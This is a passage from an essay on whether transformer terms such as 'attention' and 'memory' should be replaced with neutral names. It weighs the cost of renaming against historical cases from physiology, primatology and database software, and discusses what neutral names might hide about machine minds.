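Besides Shalizi's and Breeden's accounts of their own difficulties, there are ratings from Langer and colleagues, who asked people whether the thing named was complex and whether laypeople could understand it. "Sophisticated statistical model" scored 3.68 for complexity and "artificial intelligence" 3.76, a difference small enough to be chance. People also found the statistical term much less familiar (2.29 against 2.98). A more exact name doesn't necessarily make a method seem easier, although the word "sophisticated" probably made this one seem harder.

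How easy something seems is also a poor measure of how well people understand it. The example of "the cat sat" would make a better test. After a short lesson, students could see the attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the values 10, 4 and 0, and say what the operation outputs. The correct answer is about 7.6, and a student who answers 10 has not understood that the operation blends the values. If students who learned the operation as "attention" answered 10 more often than those who learned it as "token mixing", the old name would be misleading them about what the operation does.

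### From products to components

None of these experiments replaced "attention" with "token mixing" and measured whether people attributed a mind to the system. The closest test comes from Inie and colleagues, who wrote some product pitches using biological metaphors, a category they illustrate with "neural nets", "neurons" and "synapses". Over the two studies, people choosing which product to trust for themselves picked these versions 601 times and the plain ones 642 times, a difference chance could easily explain. But these choices measured trust, and people can distrust a product they think has a mind.

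A component's name might affect beliefs less than the terms Langer and colleagues tested. Their participants were given only the term, and Langer and colleagues argue that a term has the most influence when people have no other information. People usually encounter "attention" alongside an explanation, if they encounter it at all. They would also have to infer "it has a mind" from "it has attention". But a component's name can sound like a technical finding. A reader who discounts "artificial intelligence" as marketing might take "the model has 96 attention heads" as a fact about how the model works, and draw conclusions from it.

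A direct test would need a third name besides "attention" and "token mixing". Only "attention" is an everyday word, so people might respond differently to the two names because of familiarity rather than psychological meaning. Adding a group that learned the operation as G0034, McDermott's meaningless label, would help to separate these explanations. If "attention" produced higher ratings of mind than both other names, its psychological meaning would be the likely cause. Some participants in each group should also use a chatbot before answering, because a few minutes of fluent conversation might affect their answers more than the name does.

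Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose the word "attention" had an effect a third the size of the gap between "artificial intelligence" and "computer program", or about 0.2 points on the same scale. With the spread that Langer and colleagues found, an experimenter would need about 130 people in each group, compared with about 40 in their study, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

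## What does renaming cost, and what happened when other sciences tried it?

A new name can describe a mechanism better than the old one and still not be worth adopting, because people have to learn it and connect it with everything written under the old name. Physiologists, psychologists and programmers have tried to replace established terms, and a few of their new names are still in use.

### What a new name breaks

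Suppose a credit analyst learns how language models work from Breeden, who calls attention weights "influence weights". She wonders whether a high weight means that a word influenced the answer, so she searches for "influence weights". She may well find work on ranking academic journals, because Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin used the phrase in 1976 for a citation-based measure of a journal's standing. She may also find "influence functions", a method for estimating how much one training example affects a model's output.

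The debate she needs began in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace. Working mainly with recurrent networks, they found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation. Both titles use the old word, "attention", instead of the new one.

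Breeden gives his readers the standard terms, so this analyst would probably succeed eventually. But Breeden still needs those terms too. His paper's keywords include "Attention Models", presumably so that people can find it. He also has to call one method by its standard name, "Attention with Linear Biases", and then explain that it adds a penalty to "influence scores". To follow the wider literature, his readers have to learn both sets of terms, which gives them more to memorise than if they had started with the standard one.

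Software depends on exact names more than readers do. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, has a component called MultiheadAttention. Files of trained weights also contain labels. In a common format for Meta's Llama models, the label for a query matrix includes "self_attn" and "q_proj". If programmers renamed these parts, new software would look for labels that old files don't contain. Somebody would have to write a table matching the old names to the new ones and maintain it for as long as people used the old files. This work would be tedious but not difficult, and it wouldn't change any of the calculations.

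Longer names are a smaller but recurring drawback. A paper that uses "attention" a hundred times would gain two hundred words by changing it to "input-dependent token mixing". The many terms that include the word, such as "self-attention", "sparse attention" and "attention mask", would also need new names. Writers would soon shorten the phrase to "IDTM", from which a newcomer would learn about as little as from McDermott's G0034.

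These problems get worse when several new names compete. If five groups each replaced "attention" with a different name, readers would have ten pairs of vocabularies to translate between. If the groups all kept "attention" as a common reference, each would need only one translation. A renaming that only partly succeeds could therefore leave readers worse off than either keeping the old name or adopting a single new one.

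The easiest time to choose a name is before anyone has used it. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, posted a remark on his blog that a different phrase for "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s might have avoided much of today's confusion. In September 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio could have removed "attention" from their paper by editing one passage. Phrases can become established quickly. In *The Ethics of Terminology*, the philosopher Deroy (2023) searched for scholarly publications containing "trustworthy AI" and found more than 93,000, although she dates the European Union's first guidelines on the subject to 2018.

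Renaming "memory" would be much less disruptive than renaming "attention". "Context window", "cache" and "parameters" are already standard terms with their own literature, so writers can use them without losing the connection to earlier work. Search tools that match meanings as well as words should also make it easier to translate between old and new names, though they would need enough surrounding text to distinguish a transformer's influence weights from a journal's.

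### Have specialists stopped hearing the metaphor?

Electricians say "current" without thinking of a river, and programmers say "bug" without thinking of an insect. Defenders of "attention" can argue that the same has happened to their word, so it misleads nobody in the field. Forchheimer's usage supports them, since he seems to treat the word as just a label for the 2017 formula.

Other specialists evidently still notice the metaphor in "attention". McCormick thought the word implied that a token chooses what is relevant to it. The MIT chapter introduces the operation by describing human eyes, so students learn the comparison along with the arithmetic. Nobody seems to have measured how often experts draw on the everyday meaning.

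Willison similarly defended "AI" in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that people need an agreed term to discuss the technology at all, and that "AI" was good enough and already widely understood. He had tried "large language models" for a year. It was more accurate, but most people didn't know what it meant, so he defined it at the start of every article. Some people had also begun to replace it with "large multimodal models" for systems that handle images too.

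Readers' replies persuaded Willison to add opposing arguments to his post. One reader pointed out that "AI" means one thing to researchers and another to people who know only ChatGPT. Another, Glyph Lefkowitz, wrote that marketers and executives use the label because of this confusion, though he thought much of the deception was unintentional. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Willison apologised for the tone of his first post. He still accepted good arguments against the term, but preferred to spend his time explaining what the systems do. He wrote that he had been wrong to imply that other people should make the same choice.

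Only half of his argument applies to "attention". Specialists do need an agreed term, and they have one. But the public doesn't already understand the word in its technical sense, and a journalist or psychologist who meets it in a paper will naturally start from the everyday meaning. The word can be a dead metaphor for its author and still suggest that everyday meaning to a reader, which also makes strategic polysemy possible.

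Deroy considers a more general defence of familiar words, which is that official writers may sometimes use an inexact everyday category if it makes the message easier to understand and benefits readers. They might, for example, write "mushroom" for the underground threads that biologists call mycelia. She doesn't think this excuses "trustworthy AI". Trust, in the strict sense, involves expectations of honesty or goodwill as well as reliable performance, and she argues that supporters of the phrase exaggerate the evidence that ordinary people think of AI as human-like. Her demand is modest, because it applies to public institutions and expert committees, and because "reliable" is as short as "trustworthy", whereas "attention" has no equally convenient replacement.

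### Metaphors that suggest research

A borrowed word might also be worth keeping because it gives researchers ideas. The philosopher Richard Boyd made the best-known case for this in *Metaphor and Theory Change* (1979). He wrote that some scientific metaphors only help with teaching, such as the picture of an atom as a tiny solar system, because physicists can say what they mean without them. Others form part of a theory, because scientists use them to make claims that they can't yet state literally.

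Boyd's main examples came from psychologists who described thought as "information processing" and the brain as a kind of computer. They didn't know in advance exactly how brains resembled computers. The metaphor gave them a reason to look for further similarities, and what they found could make its meaning more precise. Boyd therefore thought a vague term could be useful, provided researchers investigated where the likeness held and where it failed.

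"Attention" is a metaphor in the other direction, from minds to machines, and it fits his account less well. Vaswani and colleagues could state the full operation as a formula, so the metaphor isn't needed to say what the network computes. It could still be needed to say what the operation contributes to the whole system, if nobody has a good literal description of that.

The word "attention" has probably prompted some research. In *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Kelvin Xu and colleagues drew on human vision when they built a network that writes captions for pictures. They compared "soft" attention, which blends information from all parts of a picture, with "hard" attention, which picks one part at a time. Thinking about where a person looks naturally suggests hard attention, but engineers could have had the idea without the word, since a program that can average several items can also choose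 one.

Neutral names suggest questions too. Abdullaev and Nguyen borrowed "twicing" from statistics because they thought of attention as smoothing, and "MLP-Mixer" treated token mixing as a task that other operations could perform. Boyd's argument is a good reason to keep several descriptions in use, but not a reason to prefer mental ones.

The argument that the metaphor suggests new ideas is also hard to reconcile with the claim that specialists no longer notice it. If a word has become a mere label, it can't suggest new comparisons to the people who use it. A defender of "attention" could consistently say that the metaphor suggested new ideas in 2014 and no longer does, but then those ideas are no reason to keep the name.

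### Renaming the senses

In 1899, the physiologists Beer, Bethe and Uexküll tried to replace the mental vocabulary of their field. In *Vorschläge zu einer objectivierenden Nomenclatur in der Physiologie des Nervensystems* ("Proposals for an Objectifying Nomenclature in the Physiology of the Nervous System"), they argued that we know sensations only from our own case and infer that other people and the higher animals have them because they move as we do. They considered this inference unscientific, but thought physiologists lacked even that basis when they described lower animals in terms of sensation.

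The three men wanted writers to separate the stimulus, the physiological process and the sensation, if there is one. For light, these are a vibration, the events from the sense organ to the animal's reaction, and the experience of seeing. Psychologists could keep the old words, but comparative physiologists would write only about stimuli and physiological processes, using new terms the men supplied, many built from Greek or Latin.

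| Familiar idea | Term proposed in 1899 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense organ | Receptor | In general use |
| Organ of sight | Photoreceptor | In general use, now usually for a cell |
| Organ of smell | Stiboreceptor, a kind of chemoreceptor | "Chemoreceptor" survived |
| Response changed by experience | Antiklise | Disappeared |
| Memory | Remanence of the stimulus | Disappeared in this sense |

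The proposal drew attention, but within a decade people who agreed that the old words should be replaced were using different new ones. Ziegler (1900) began *Theoretisches zur Tierpsychologie und vergleichenden Neurophysiologie*, a paper on the theory of animal psychology, with the proposal, and Pütter (1902) reviewed it in a journal of psychology and sensory physiology. According to the psychologist Washburn (1908), in *The Animal Mind*, Ziegler approved of the scheme but added his own terms for inherited and acquired reactions. J. P. Nuel, another supporter, devised a separate vocabulary that replaced "sight" with "ikonoreaction".

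The priest and ant specialist Erich Wasmann called the new terminology cumbersome and scholastic. He said that if Ziegler couldn't use a word like "seeing" without humanising animals, that was Ziegler's own fault. Washburn was more sympathetic. She saw no serious objection to objective terms in physiology and thought they might prevent confusion, as long as psychologists could keep their own terms. She kept such terms in her chapter titles "The Memory Idea" and "Some Aspects of Attention". But her summary changed "remanence", meaning what remains of a stimulus, to "resonance", which suggests something quite different. Her mistake suggests that even a sympathetic and learned reader can get an unfamiliar word wrong.

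In *Ueber die Stellung der vergleichenden Physiologie zur Hypothese der Tierseele*, a reply to Wasmann on the hypothesis of an animal soul, Uexküll (1900) illustrated the new style with an example about ants. A traditional writer might say that the memory of the nest's smell came back into an ant's consciousness. Uexküll would say that the excitation left in the central organ by the nest substance became effective again. The German sentences have 14 and 15 words, so the neutral version adds almost no length. He claimed that the mental version added nothing an objective one could not express, and that it misled readers into thinking the researcher knew something about an ant's mental images.

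Uexküll's own sentence also goes beyond the evidence. Someone who watches an ant return to its nest hasn't observed an excitation surviving in its nervous system. He replaced an unproved statement about the ant's mind with an unproved one about its nerves, and the new one sounds more like a measurement. Breeden's term "influence weights" has the same fault.

The vocabulary also came with a doctrine. Beer and colleagues wrote that comparing animals with machines has scientific value, but attributing human qualities to animals does not. They used "antiklise" for everything that others called conscious action, and declared that the question of consciousness doesn't exist for comparative physiology. Because their vocabulary ruled out the question in advance, it wasn't neutral about whether animals are conscious. Washburn objected that we also infer other people's minds from their behaviour, so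 anyone who refuses all such inferences has to give up human psychology too.

The authors did not continue to support the scheme as a group. Beer left science after a private scandal. Uexküll turned to studying the world as it appears to each animal, the work he is now known for. Psychologists who wanted to study behaviour without reference to minds nevertheless treated the paper as a founding text.

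"Receptor" probably lasted because it filled a gap. Many molluscs react to stimuli over their whole skin, and neither "eye" nor "nose" describes a sensitive patch of skin. The 1899 paper also gave a test for the term. An anatomist had to find nerve endings, and a physiologist had to show that a stimulus applied there could produce a change in the animal even if it was too weak or unsuitable to work a muscle or gland directly. "Remanence of the stimulus" had to compete with "memory", a shorter, familiar word. "Token mixing" resembles "receptor", since engineers needed a word for an unnamed class of operations. "Influence weights" looks more like "remanence", since it competes with a familiar term.

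The comparison is limited because Beer and colleagues had to coin terms for processes they couldn't observe in detail, whereas anyone with a transformer's weights can calculate every step. Shared ancestry also gave some reason to think the old words were literally true of animals, at least of our closer relatives, but that reason doesn't apply to transformers.

### Two years without emotions

In *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946), the psychologist Donald Hebb described an attempt by researchers at the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology to do without emotional terms. For two years they kept formal records of what their adult chimpanzees did, hoping to describe objectively how the animals differed. They got only "an almost endless series of specific acts", in which they could find no order or meaning.

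Staff who used human terms could describe an animal's character quickly, and newcomers who heard the description could handle the animal more safely. Hebb concluded that the emotional words described a pattern in the behaviour that the neutral records did not capture, whatever those words might imply about consciousness.

He identified some of the patterns. "Shy" meant that a chimpanzee avoided unfamiliar people but not familiar ones, so an observer who saw only one encounter with a stranger couldn't tell shyness from a general fear of humans. The staff called one chimpanzee, Bimba, quick-tempered, and said that another, Pati, hated people. Their attacks looked much the same, but the rest of the time Bimba was usually friendly and Pati hardly ever was.

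The same case shows how these words can mislead. The staff believed that Bimba attacked openly and only when somebody seemed to threaten or tease her, while Pati attacked by stealth. When they kept records, they found that Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati and sometimes lured people within reach by seeming friendly. They had remembered what the words "anger" and "hate" led them to expect. The neutral records corrected the mistake, so the laboratory benefited from both kinds of description.

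Hebb wanted researchers to start from the intuitive categories of emotion and then find out which behaviour those categories depended on, which is a narrower conclusion than a defence of everyday talk. He used "emotion" for a state of the nervous system, inferred from behaviour, that makes certain actions more likely. His staff usually declined to name an emotion. They simply called Kambi, whose aggression followed no pattern they could recognise, a "screw-ball".

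The two-year attempt is weak evidence against neutral names in general. Hebb gave no figures for how much better newcomers did with the emotional descriptions, and the attempt involved only one laboratory. The records may also have failed because they listed single acts rather than because they avoided emotional words. "Avoids strangers but not familiar staff" captures what Hebb meant by "shy" without using an emotional term.

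A complete record of a transformer would be just as unreadable. In the basic 2017 model, the part that processes the source sentence has six layers of eight heads. Each head produces 10,000 attention weights for a text of 100 tokens, so the 48 heads produce 480,000. "This head mostly connects 'its' with the word it refers to" is a useful summary of thousands of those weights, and it doesn't need a mental term either.

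Hebb's argument depended on how close chimpanzees are to us. He called jealousy in an earthworm "obvious nonsense", and he noted that trained observers use human terms more after six months with chimpanzees than after a lifetime with dogs. Washburn had earlier questioned calling a wasp "angry", because human anger consists largely of bodily sensations such as a faster heartbeat and altered breathing, and a wasp has no lungs and a very different circulation. A transformer has no body, but because it is trained on human writing, its output resembles ours in a way that no insect's behaviour does.

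A second mismatch is that Hebb's words described whole animals over months or years, whereas "attention" names one operation inside a system. His findings are more relevant to whether to call a chatbot "sycophantic", because that word summarises a pattern of behaviour and helps users predict it.

### Apes that "reconcile"

Frans de Waal, a Dutch primatologist, had to defend the word "reconciliation". He and Angeline van Roosmalen watched the large chimpanzee colony at Arnhem Zoo and found that opponents often sought each other out soon after a fight. *Reconciliation and Consolation among Chimpanzees* (1979) reported that kissing was typical of these meetings, while a chimpanzee that had not taken part in the fight was more likely to give an embrace. Some colleagues preferred the term "post-conflict contact", and de Waal objected to calling a kiss "mouth-to-mouth contact".

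"Reconciliation" implies that the animals are repairing a relationship, while "mouth-to-mouth contact" only describes what they do. If they are repairing a relationship, they should come together sooner after a fight than at other times. De Waal and Deborah Yoshihara tested this in rhesus monkeys in 1983 by watching former opponents after a fight and again at a comparable time on another day. Suppose observers do this for 100 fights. The pair make friendly contact sooner after the fight in 40 cases and sooner on the other day in 10, and there is no difference in the other 50. Subtracting 10 from 40 leaves 30, so about 30 per cent of the fights led to contact that chance meetings don't explain.

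Other predictions followed. Filippo Aureli and Carel van Schaik found that long-tailed macaques scratched themselves more, a sign of stress, after being attacked, and scratched less once the opponents had made friendly contact. Marina Cords and Sylvie Thurnheer trained pairs of macaques to cooperate for food, which made each partner more valuable to the other. The pairs then reconciled about three times as often.

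The debate continued after the word "reconciliation" was accepted. Joan Silk used the term in her 1996 paper *Why Do Primates Reconcile?* while arguing that friendly contact may simply signal that the fight is over and that the animal means no further harm, without repairing anything in the long term. "Reconciliation" passed McDermott's test fairly well, because its users worked out what would have to be true for the name to fit and then checked.

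A plainer phrase such as "friendly contact between recent opponents" might have led to the same experiments, since it also connects the kiss with the fight. A description of lips alone would probably have hidden the question. "Attention" has been tested less in this way. Defending it as de Waal defended "reconciliation" would require saying what the operation should do if it resembles attention in people, and what result would count against the name.

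De Waal could also appeal to ancestry. He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar processes produce the behaviour. Transformers, however, can write humanlike apologies because their training text contains many apologies, and this explanation holds even if the underlying process differs from the human one.

### From "slave" to "replica"

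Programmers recently carried out a large and fairly successful renaming. For decades, they called a database that holds the main copy of some data the "master" and one that copies from it the "slave". Many people objected to the reference to slavery. In 2014 the developers of Django, a toolkit for building websites, replaced these terms in their documentation with "leader" and "follower", and then with "primary" and "replica". Other projects followed, especially in 2020. That year GitHub, a site where programmers share code, also began calling the main line of a new project "main" instead of "master".

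The developers of MySQL, one of the most widely used databases, made the change in stages. In October 2020 they added the command START REPLICA but kept START SLAVE working, so users could update their programs when it suited them. In 2024 they released a version that no longer accepted the old command.

Several things made this feasible. Each project had maintainers with the authority to change its commands and manuals. The old and new commands could run side by side, so users didn't all have to switch on the same day. "Replica" is also short, and it describes the second machine better than "slave" did, since that machine holds a copy of the database. Many programmers also wanted the change for moral reasons unrelated to technical clarity, which gave them a motive to put up with the inconvenience.

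Engineers didn't settle on one replacement for "master" and "slave". MySQL uses "source" and "replica", other databases use "primary" and "standby", and hardware engineers often say "controller" and "peripheral" or "controller" and "target". Having several names has caused less trouble here than it would for attention, because people usually meet each pair in a particular product's manual. Some of the pairs also distinguish relationships that "master" and "slave" blurred. A standby database is there to take over if the main one fails, while a peripheral never takes over from its controller.

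The developers of a toolkit like PyTorch could copy MySQL's method and quickly give MultiheadAttention a second name. Changing the term in research papers would be harder, because nobody has the authority to change a field's vocabulary, published articles keep their titles, and no software stops an author from writing "attention". The word also raises no moral objection comparable to the one against "slave", and its proposed replacements are longer or less exact.

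Renaming "memory" in a chatbot's settings is much closer to the database case, because one company controls the menu, the help pages and the code behind them. It could change the label to "saved notes" in its next update and keep "memory" as a search term in the help pages, so customers who knew the old word could still find the button that deletes the notes.

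## Do neutral names hide similarities that bear on whether a system has a mind?

A new name can be accurate and cheap to adopt and still leave people with a wrong idea of the system. Suppose a transformer had something like attention or memory in the sense that matters for having a mind. People who knew its parts only as a token mixer and a cache might never think to ask about it. The worry amounts to this argument:

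1. Whether a system has a mind depends at least partly on its functional organisation, meaning what its parts do for one another and for the whole.
2. Neutral names leave that organisation out.
3. Readers take the absence of mental words as evidence that the mental functions are absent.
4. Therefore neutral names bias people's judgement against minds.

### Organisation and living cells

Functionalists think a state is a memory or a pain because of the job it does, so anything with the right organisation could have one, whatever it is made of. People who tie minds to biology disagree. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses the AI company Anthropic invited to its own research, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long (2026) describe two biological views of conscious experience. One is that conscious states in animals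 have functions too finely detailed for present computer hardware to reproduce. The other is that experience needs living cells for some reason beyond the jobs the cells do.

Most people on either side can accept that organisation matters at least partly. Under deep anaesthesia a person's brain cells are still alive, but they work together differently. Someone who thinks living cells are necessary can therefore agree that the cells also have to be organised in the right way. But this agreement doesn't help the argument about transformers. If living cells are necessary, a transformer has no experiences however it is organised, so a name that left out its organisation would hide nothing relevant to whether it has experiences.

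But having a mind may involve more than having experiences. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and controlling action. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues report wide agreement that an AI system could in principle have access consciousness, because this is a matter of how it processes information. Whether it could have phenomenal consciousness is much more controversial. The claim that organisation matters is therefore better supported for reasoning and recall than for pain.

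### A neuron as a weighted sum

In a simple textbook model, a nerve cell multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection and adds the results. If three cells fire 10, 4 and 0 times a second, and the connection strengths are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the total is 7.66. This is the same as the output for "sat" with rounded weights.

The phrase "it computes a weighted sum" can describe a waking brain, a few cells in a dish or a spreadsheet, so it is not evidence for or against a transformer having a mind. If it showed that a transformer has no mind, it would show the same about any brain it describes.

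The redescription doesn't show that brains and transformers are alike either. The arithmetic describes a transformer exactly, but it is a simplification of a nerve cell that leaves out the cell's chemistry and much of its behaviour over time. Floridi and Nobre complain that brain scientists have borrowed too many words from computing, such as "encoding", "filtering" and "channel", and have come to treat a pattern of brain activity as a sufficient explanation of an experience. On their view, the plain name leaves something out when it is applied to a person. People disagree about whether it leaves out anything similar when it is applied to a transformer.

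Not every neutral name leaves out what the operation is for. "Kernel smoothing" and "weighted average" certainly do, but "input-dependent routing" leaves out less, because it indicates that the content of the text determines which information reaches which position. Like "messages", though, "routing" has the drawback of suggesting separate deliveries.

The old names also omit a lot. Someone who learns that a system has "attention" doesn't learn what the system uses the selected information for, how long that information stays available, or how many other processes can use it. Theories of consciousness are mostly about such facts, which concern the whole system, and a name for a single component is unlikely to convey them.

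### Missing words and missing minds

Readers may treat a missing mental word as evidence of a missing mental function, but no experiment has yet tested this by renaming a transformer's components and measuring the effect on mind attribution. A difference between two groups of readers would not be enough to show that either was biased. Suppose people who read "attention" put the chance that a system has a mind at 30 per cent, and people who read "token mixing" put it at 10 per cent. The neutral name has removed a bias if the evidence supports 10 per cent, but has created one if the evidence supports 30. To tell which, an experimenter would need an independent estimate of the right answer, and nobody has one that both sides accept.

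The inference would be a mistake in any case. A recipe that doesn't mention vitamins is no evidence that the dish has none.

Frans de Waal, who defended the word "reconciliation" for chimpanzees, thought that scientists made a mistake of this kind about animals. He argued that researchers were trained to fear anthropomorphism but had no word for the opposite error, so he coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal, before seeing the evidence, to recognise traits that people and other animals may share. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, call it "anthropectomy", from the Greek for "human" and "cutting out".

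Both words can refer to several things. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* distinguishes the act of withholding human qualities from an animal without good reason, a psychological tendency to do so, and a statistical method that starts by assuming the animal lacks them. The vocabulary that the physiologists proposed in 1899 committed its users to anthropodenial. "Token mixing" does not, and a reader who concludes from the term that no mind could be present is adding that conclusion.

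### What to assume before testing

Scientists testing an animal for an ability normally start with a null hypothesis, an assumption they keep unless the results count strongly enough against it. In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss note that the null hypothesis is generally that the animal lacks the ability. The standard method, developed by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, limits how often researchers reject a true null hypothesis, commonly to 5 per cent of cases.

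Suppose researchers test 200 species for an ability that half of them have. The test detects the ability in only 40 per cent of the species that have it and wrongly finds it in 5 per cent of those that don't. It therefore misses 60 species that have the ability and wrongly credits five that lack it. A total of 155 species fail the test, and anyone who concludes that they all lack the ability will be wrong about 39 per cent of them.

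De Waal and others suspected that psychology's methods were biased in this way. Andrews and Huss agree that researchers are sometimes biased in practice, but they don't think the bias comes from using Neyman and Pearson's method properly. They argue that preferring false negatives to false positives can't justify preferring to wrongly deny animals human qualities rather than wrongly grant them. If the null hypothesis is that the animal has the ability, then wrongly denying it is the false positive. Researchers therefore need some reason other than the method itself for choosing which error it protects against.

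*Experiment and Animal Minds* (2022) argues that researchers should choose the hypothesis with the best evidence as the null, rather than the simplest one, as they usually do. This would often favor the hypothesis that chimpanzees have a given mental capacity, because their kinship with us counts as evidence before any experiment begins. The effect is less clear for a transformer. There is excellent evidence that the operation called attention takes a weighted average, but that is compatible with its having or lacking the role that attention has in a person. Someone who assumes that it has no mental role because it is only token mixing, or that it has one because it is called attention, is treating an untested hypothesis as the best-supported one.

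### Should a mental word ever be extended literally?

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that biologists may be speaking literally when they write that fruit flies decide or that nerve cells prefer some stimulus, and that these words can refer to the same capacities as they do in people. In her view, we used to think only people and similar animals had these capacities because we had not yet found them elsewhere.

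Part of Figdor's case rests on shared mathematics. Psychologists explain many quick human choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up, with some random noise, until it reaches the limit for one of the options and the person responds. If the limit is 20 units and evidence arrives at an average of 2 units a step, the choice takes about 10 steps. At half a unit a step, it takes about 40, and the noise has more chance to carry the total to the wrong limit. The model therefore predicts that hard choices are slower and less accurate. Fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of an odour show the same pattern, and Figdor takes the model's success in both cases as a reason to think that flies decide.

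To use her argument, defenders of "attention" would need to show that softmax followed by a weighted average is a good account of human attention, and they haven't done so yet. The drift-diffusion model was already an established account of human decisions before anyone applied it to flies. If a shared formula were enough, the forecaster's calculation would also count as attending to weather stations, because its numbers are identical to the transformer's.

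People who prefer neutral names can accept all of this and still think that a name is the wrong place to record a similarity. "Attention" could mean that the system selects some information, that selecting it saves effort, that the selection depends on what the system is doing, or that the system can concentrate on request. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Other people can more easily test a claim, and show that it is wrong if it is, when the writer states it in a sentence instead of leaving it to the name.

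That argument is persuasive about reporting a similarity but less so about finding one. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* lists another use of anthropomorphism: researchers can generate hypotheses about animals by projecting human qualities onto them. If neutral names stopped people from having such ideas, nobody would propose the similarities that needed testing. Three cases from research on transformers give some idea of how likely neutral names are to do this.

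### Attention: sharing, selecting and saving effort

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay compared the two meanings of "attention" in a 2020 review, *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*. She describes attention in general as the flexible control of limited computational resources. In people and animals, this includes alertness, selecting places or features in a scene, and the executive control that keeps someone on one task instead of another.

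A transformer's attention weights are like a limited resource in that they must add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Psychologists often explain human attention as a way of coping with more information than we can process in full, but the standard attention operation in a transformer doesn't save effort in this way. It computes a score for every available token before giving any of them a low weight, so scoring a token takes the same amount of computation whether it ends up with almost no weight or nearly all of it.

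The competition in softmax has a counterpart in neuroscience, but the name "attention" does little to identify it. In 2009 John Reynolds and David Heeger proposed a model of visual attention in which the brain divides each nerve cell's response by the pooled activity of cells around it, somewhat as softmax divides by a total. In their model, attention is a separate factor that boosts some signals before the division, which happens whether or not the animal is attending. They call the division, the step most like softmax, "normalization", which is not a mental name.

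Lindsay also co-wrote the latest list of consciousness indicators with nineteen others. Butlin, Long and colleagues published their first list in 2023 and a new version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. They derive the indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. Each indicator is meant to raise or lower the estimated probability that a system is conscious, not to settle whether it is.

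Two of the theories involve attention. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store that many specialised processes can use. As Butlin, Shiller and colleagues restate them, the matching conditions include a limited-capacity store with a mechanism that selects what enters, and selection that depends on what the store already contains. According to attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. The matching condition in the 2023 list was a model that represents attention and helps to control it.

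Running the formula alone meets neither requirement. It produces weights but no limited store, and a table of weights is not a model of those weights. Someone who ticks off "attention" because a transformer has an operation of that name makes the same mistake as someone who argues from the name that the transformer has part of a mind. The neutral name is safer here because an assessor who reads it is more likely to look for the store or the model.

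### Memory: a likeness found in the equations

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can restore a whole one from a damaged copy, much as a person can recall a song from its first few notes. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues developed a modern version in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), and proved that its rule for restoring a pattern is, with suitable matrices, the transformer's attention formula:

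new state = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The columns of X are the stored patterns, ξ is the damaged copy, and β is a number that controls how strongly the best match dominates. In a transformer β is 1/√d.

Suppose the network stores two patterns, A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and B = (1, −1, 1, −1), and the damaged copy is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is A with its second half set to zero. Its dot product is 2 with A and 0 with B. If β is 4, the scores are 8 and 0, so A gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight and the output is almost exactly A, with the missing half filled in.

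The transformer's β for vectors with four entries is only 0.5. The scores are then 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is about (1, 0.46, −0.46, −1), a partial repair. Repeatedly feeding the output back in makes it worse, as it drifts towards (1, 0, 0, −1), the even blend of A and B. With β at 4, the output stays at A.

The same formula can therefore recall one item or merge several, depending on the numbers. Longer vectors can produce much larger dot products, so real attention heads can do either. When Ramsauer and colleagues examined trained language models, they found that heads in the first layers mostly averaged over many tokens, while heads in later layers tended to average over smaller groups, which is still some way from recalling a single memory.

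Neither name for the operation pointed to this connection, because "token mixing" doesn't suggest a mental faculty and "attention" suggests the wrong one. Ramsauer and colleagues found it by comparing equations, and someone who knew the operation as "kernel smoothing" could have done the same. A mental name can evidently hide one mental similarity by making people think of another.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), by Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie, uses the idea of keys and values to explain human memory. Many older models use one pattern for both storing a memory and finding it. Gershman, Fiete and Irie argue that the two jobs have different requirements. The patterns used to find memories, the keys, have to differ clearly from one another, while the stored contents, the values, have to keep their detail. A memory that separates the two can meet both requirements. They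 suggest that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, may hold something like the keys, with the values in the outer cortex. Forgetting could then often be a failure to find a memory that still exists, as when someone can't think of a dog's name but recognises it on hearing it.

"Key" and "value" are database terms, not psychological ones, yet neuroscientists drew from them a hypothesis about human memory that they could not have drawn from the word "memory". The shared mathematics, with the help of these terms, revealed a similarity that the usual names had not.

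The similarity is between operations, and the systems around them differ. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in another response Anthropic invited, observe that a language model lacks episodic memory, the kind that records events in one's life, because a conversation leaves its connections unchanged. They also note that its attention mechanism can access all earlier tokens equally, however far back they are, which is very unlike a person's access to the past.

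### One discovery with two names

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave one discovery both a coined name and a borrowed one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the "J-space" and argues that it works like a global workspace. The "J" stands for the Jacobian, a table of rates of change that has nothing to do with minds.

They were looking for information inside a model that the model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in a token's vector alters the vectors that come out of the last layer, at that position and later ones:

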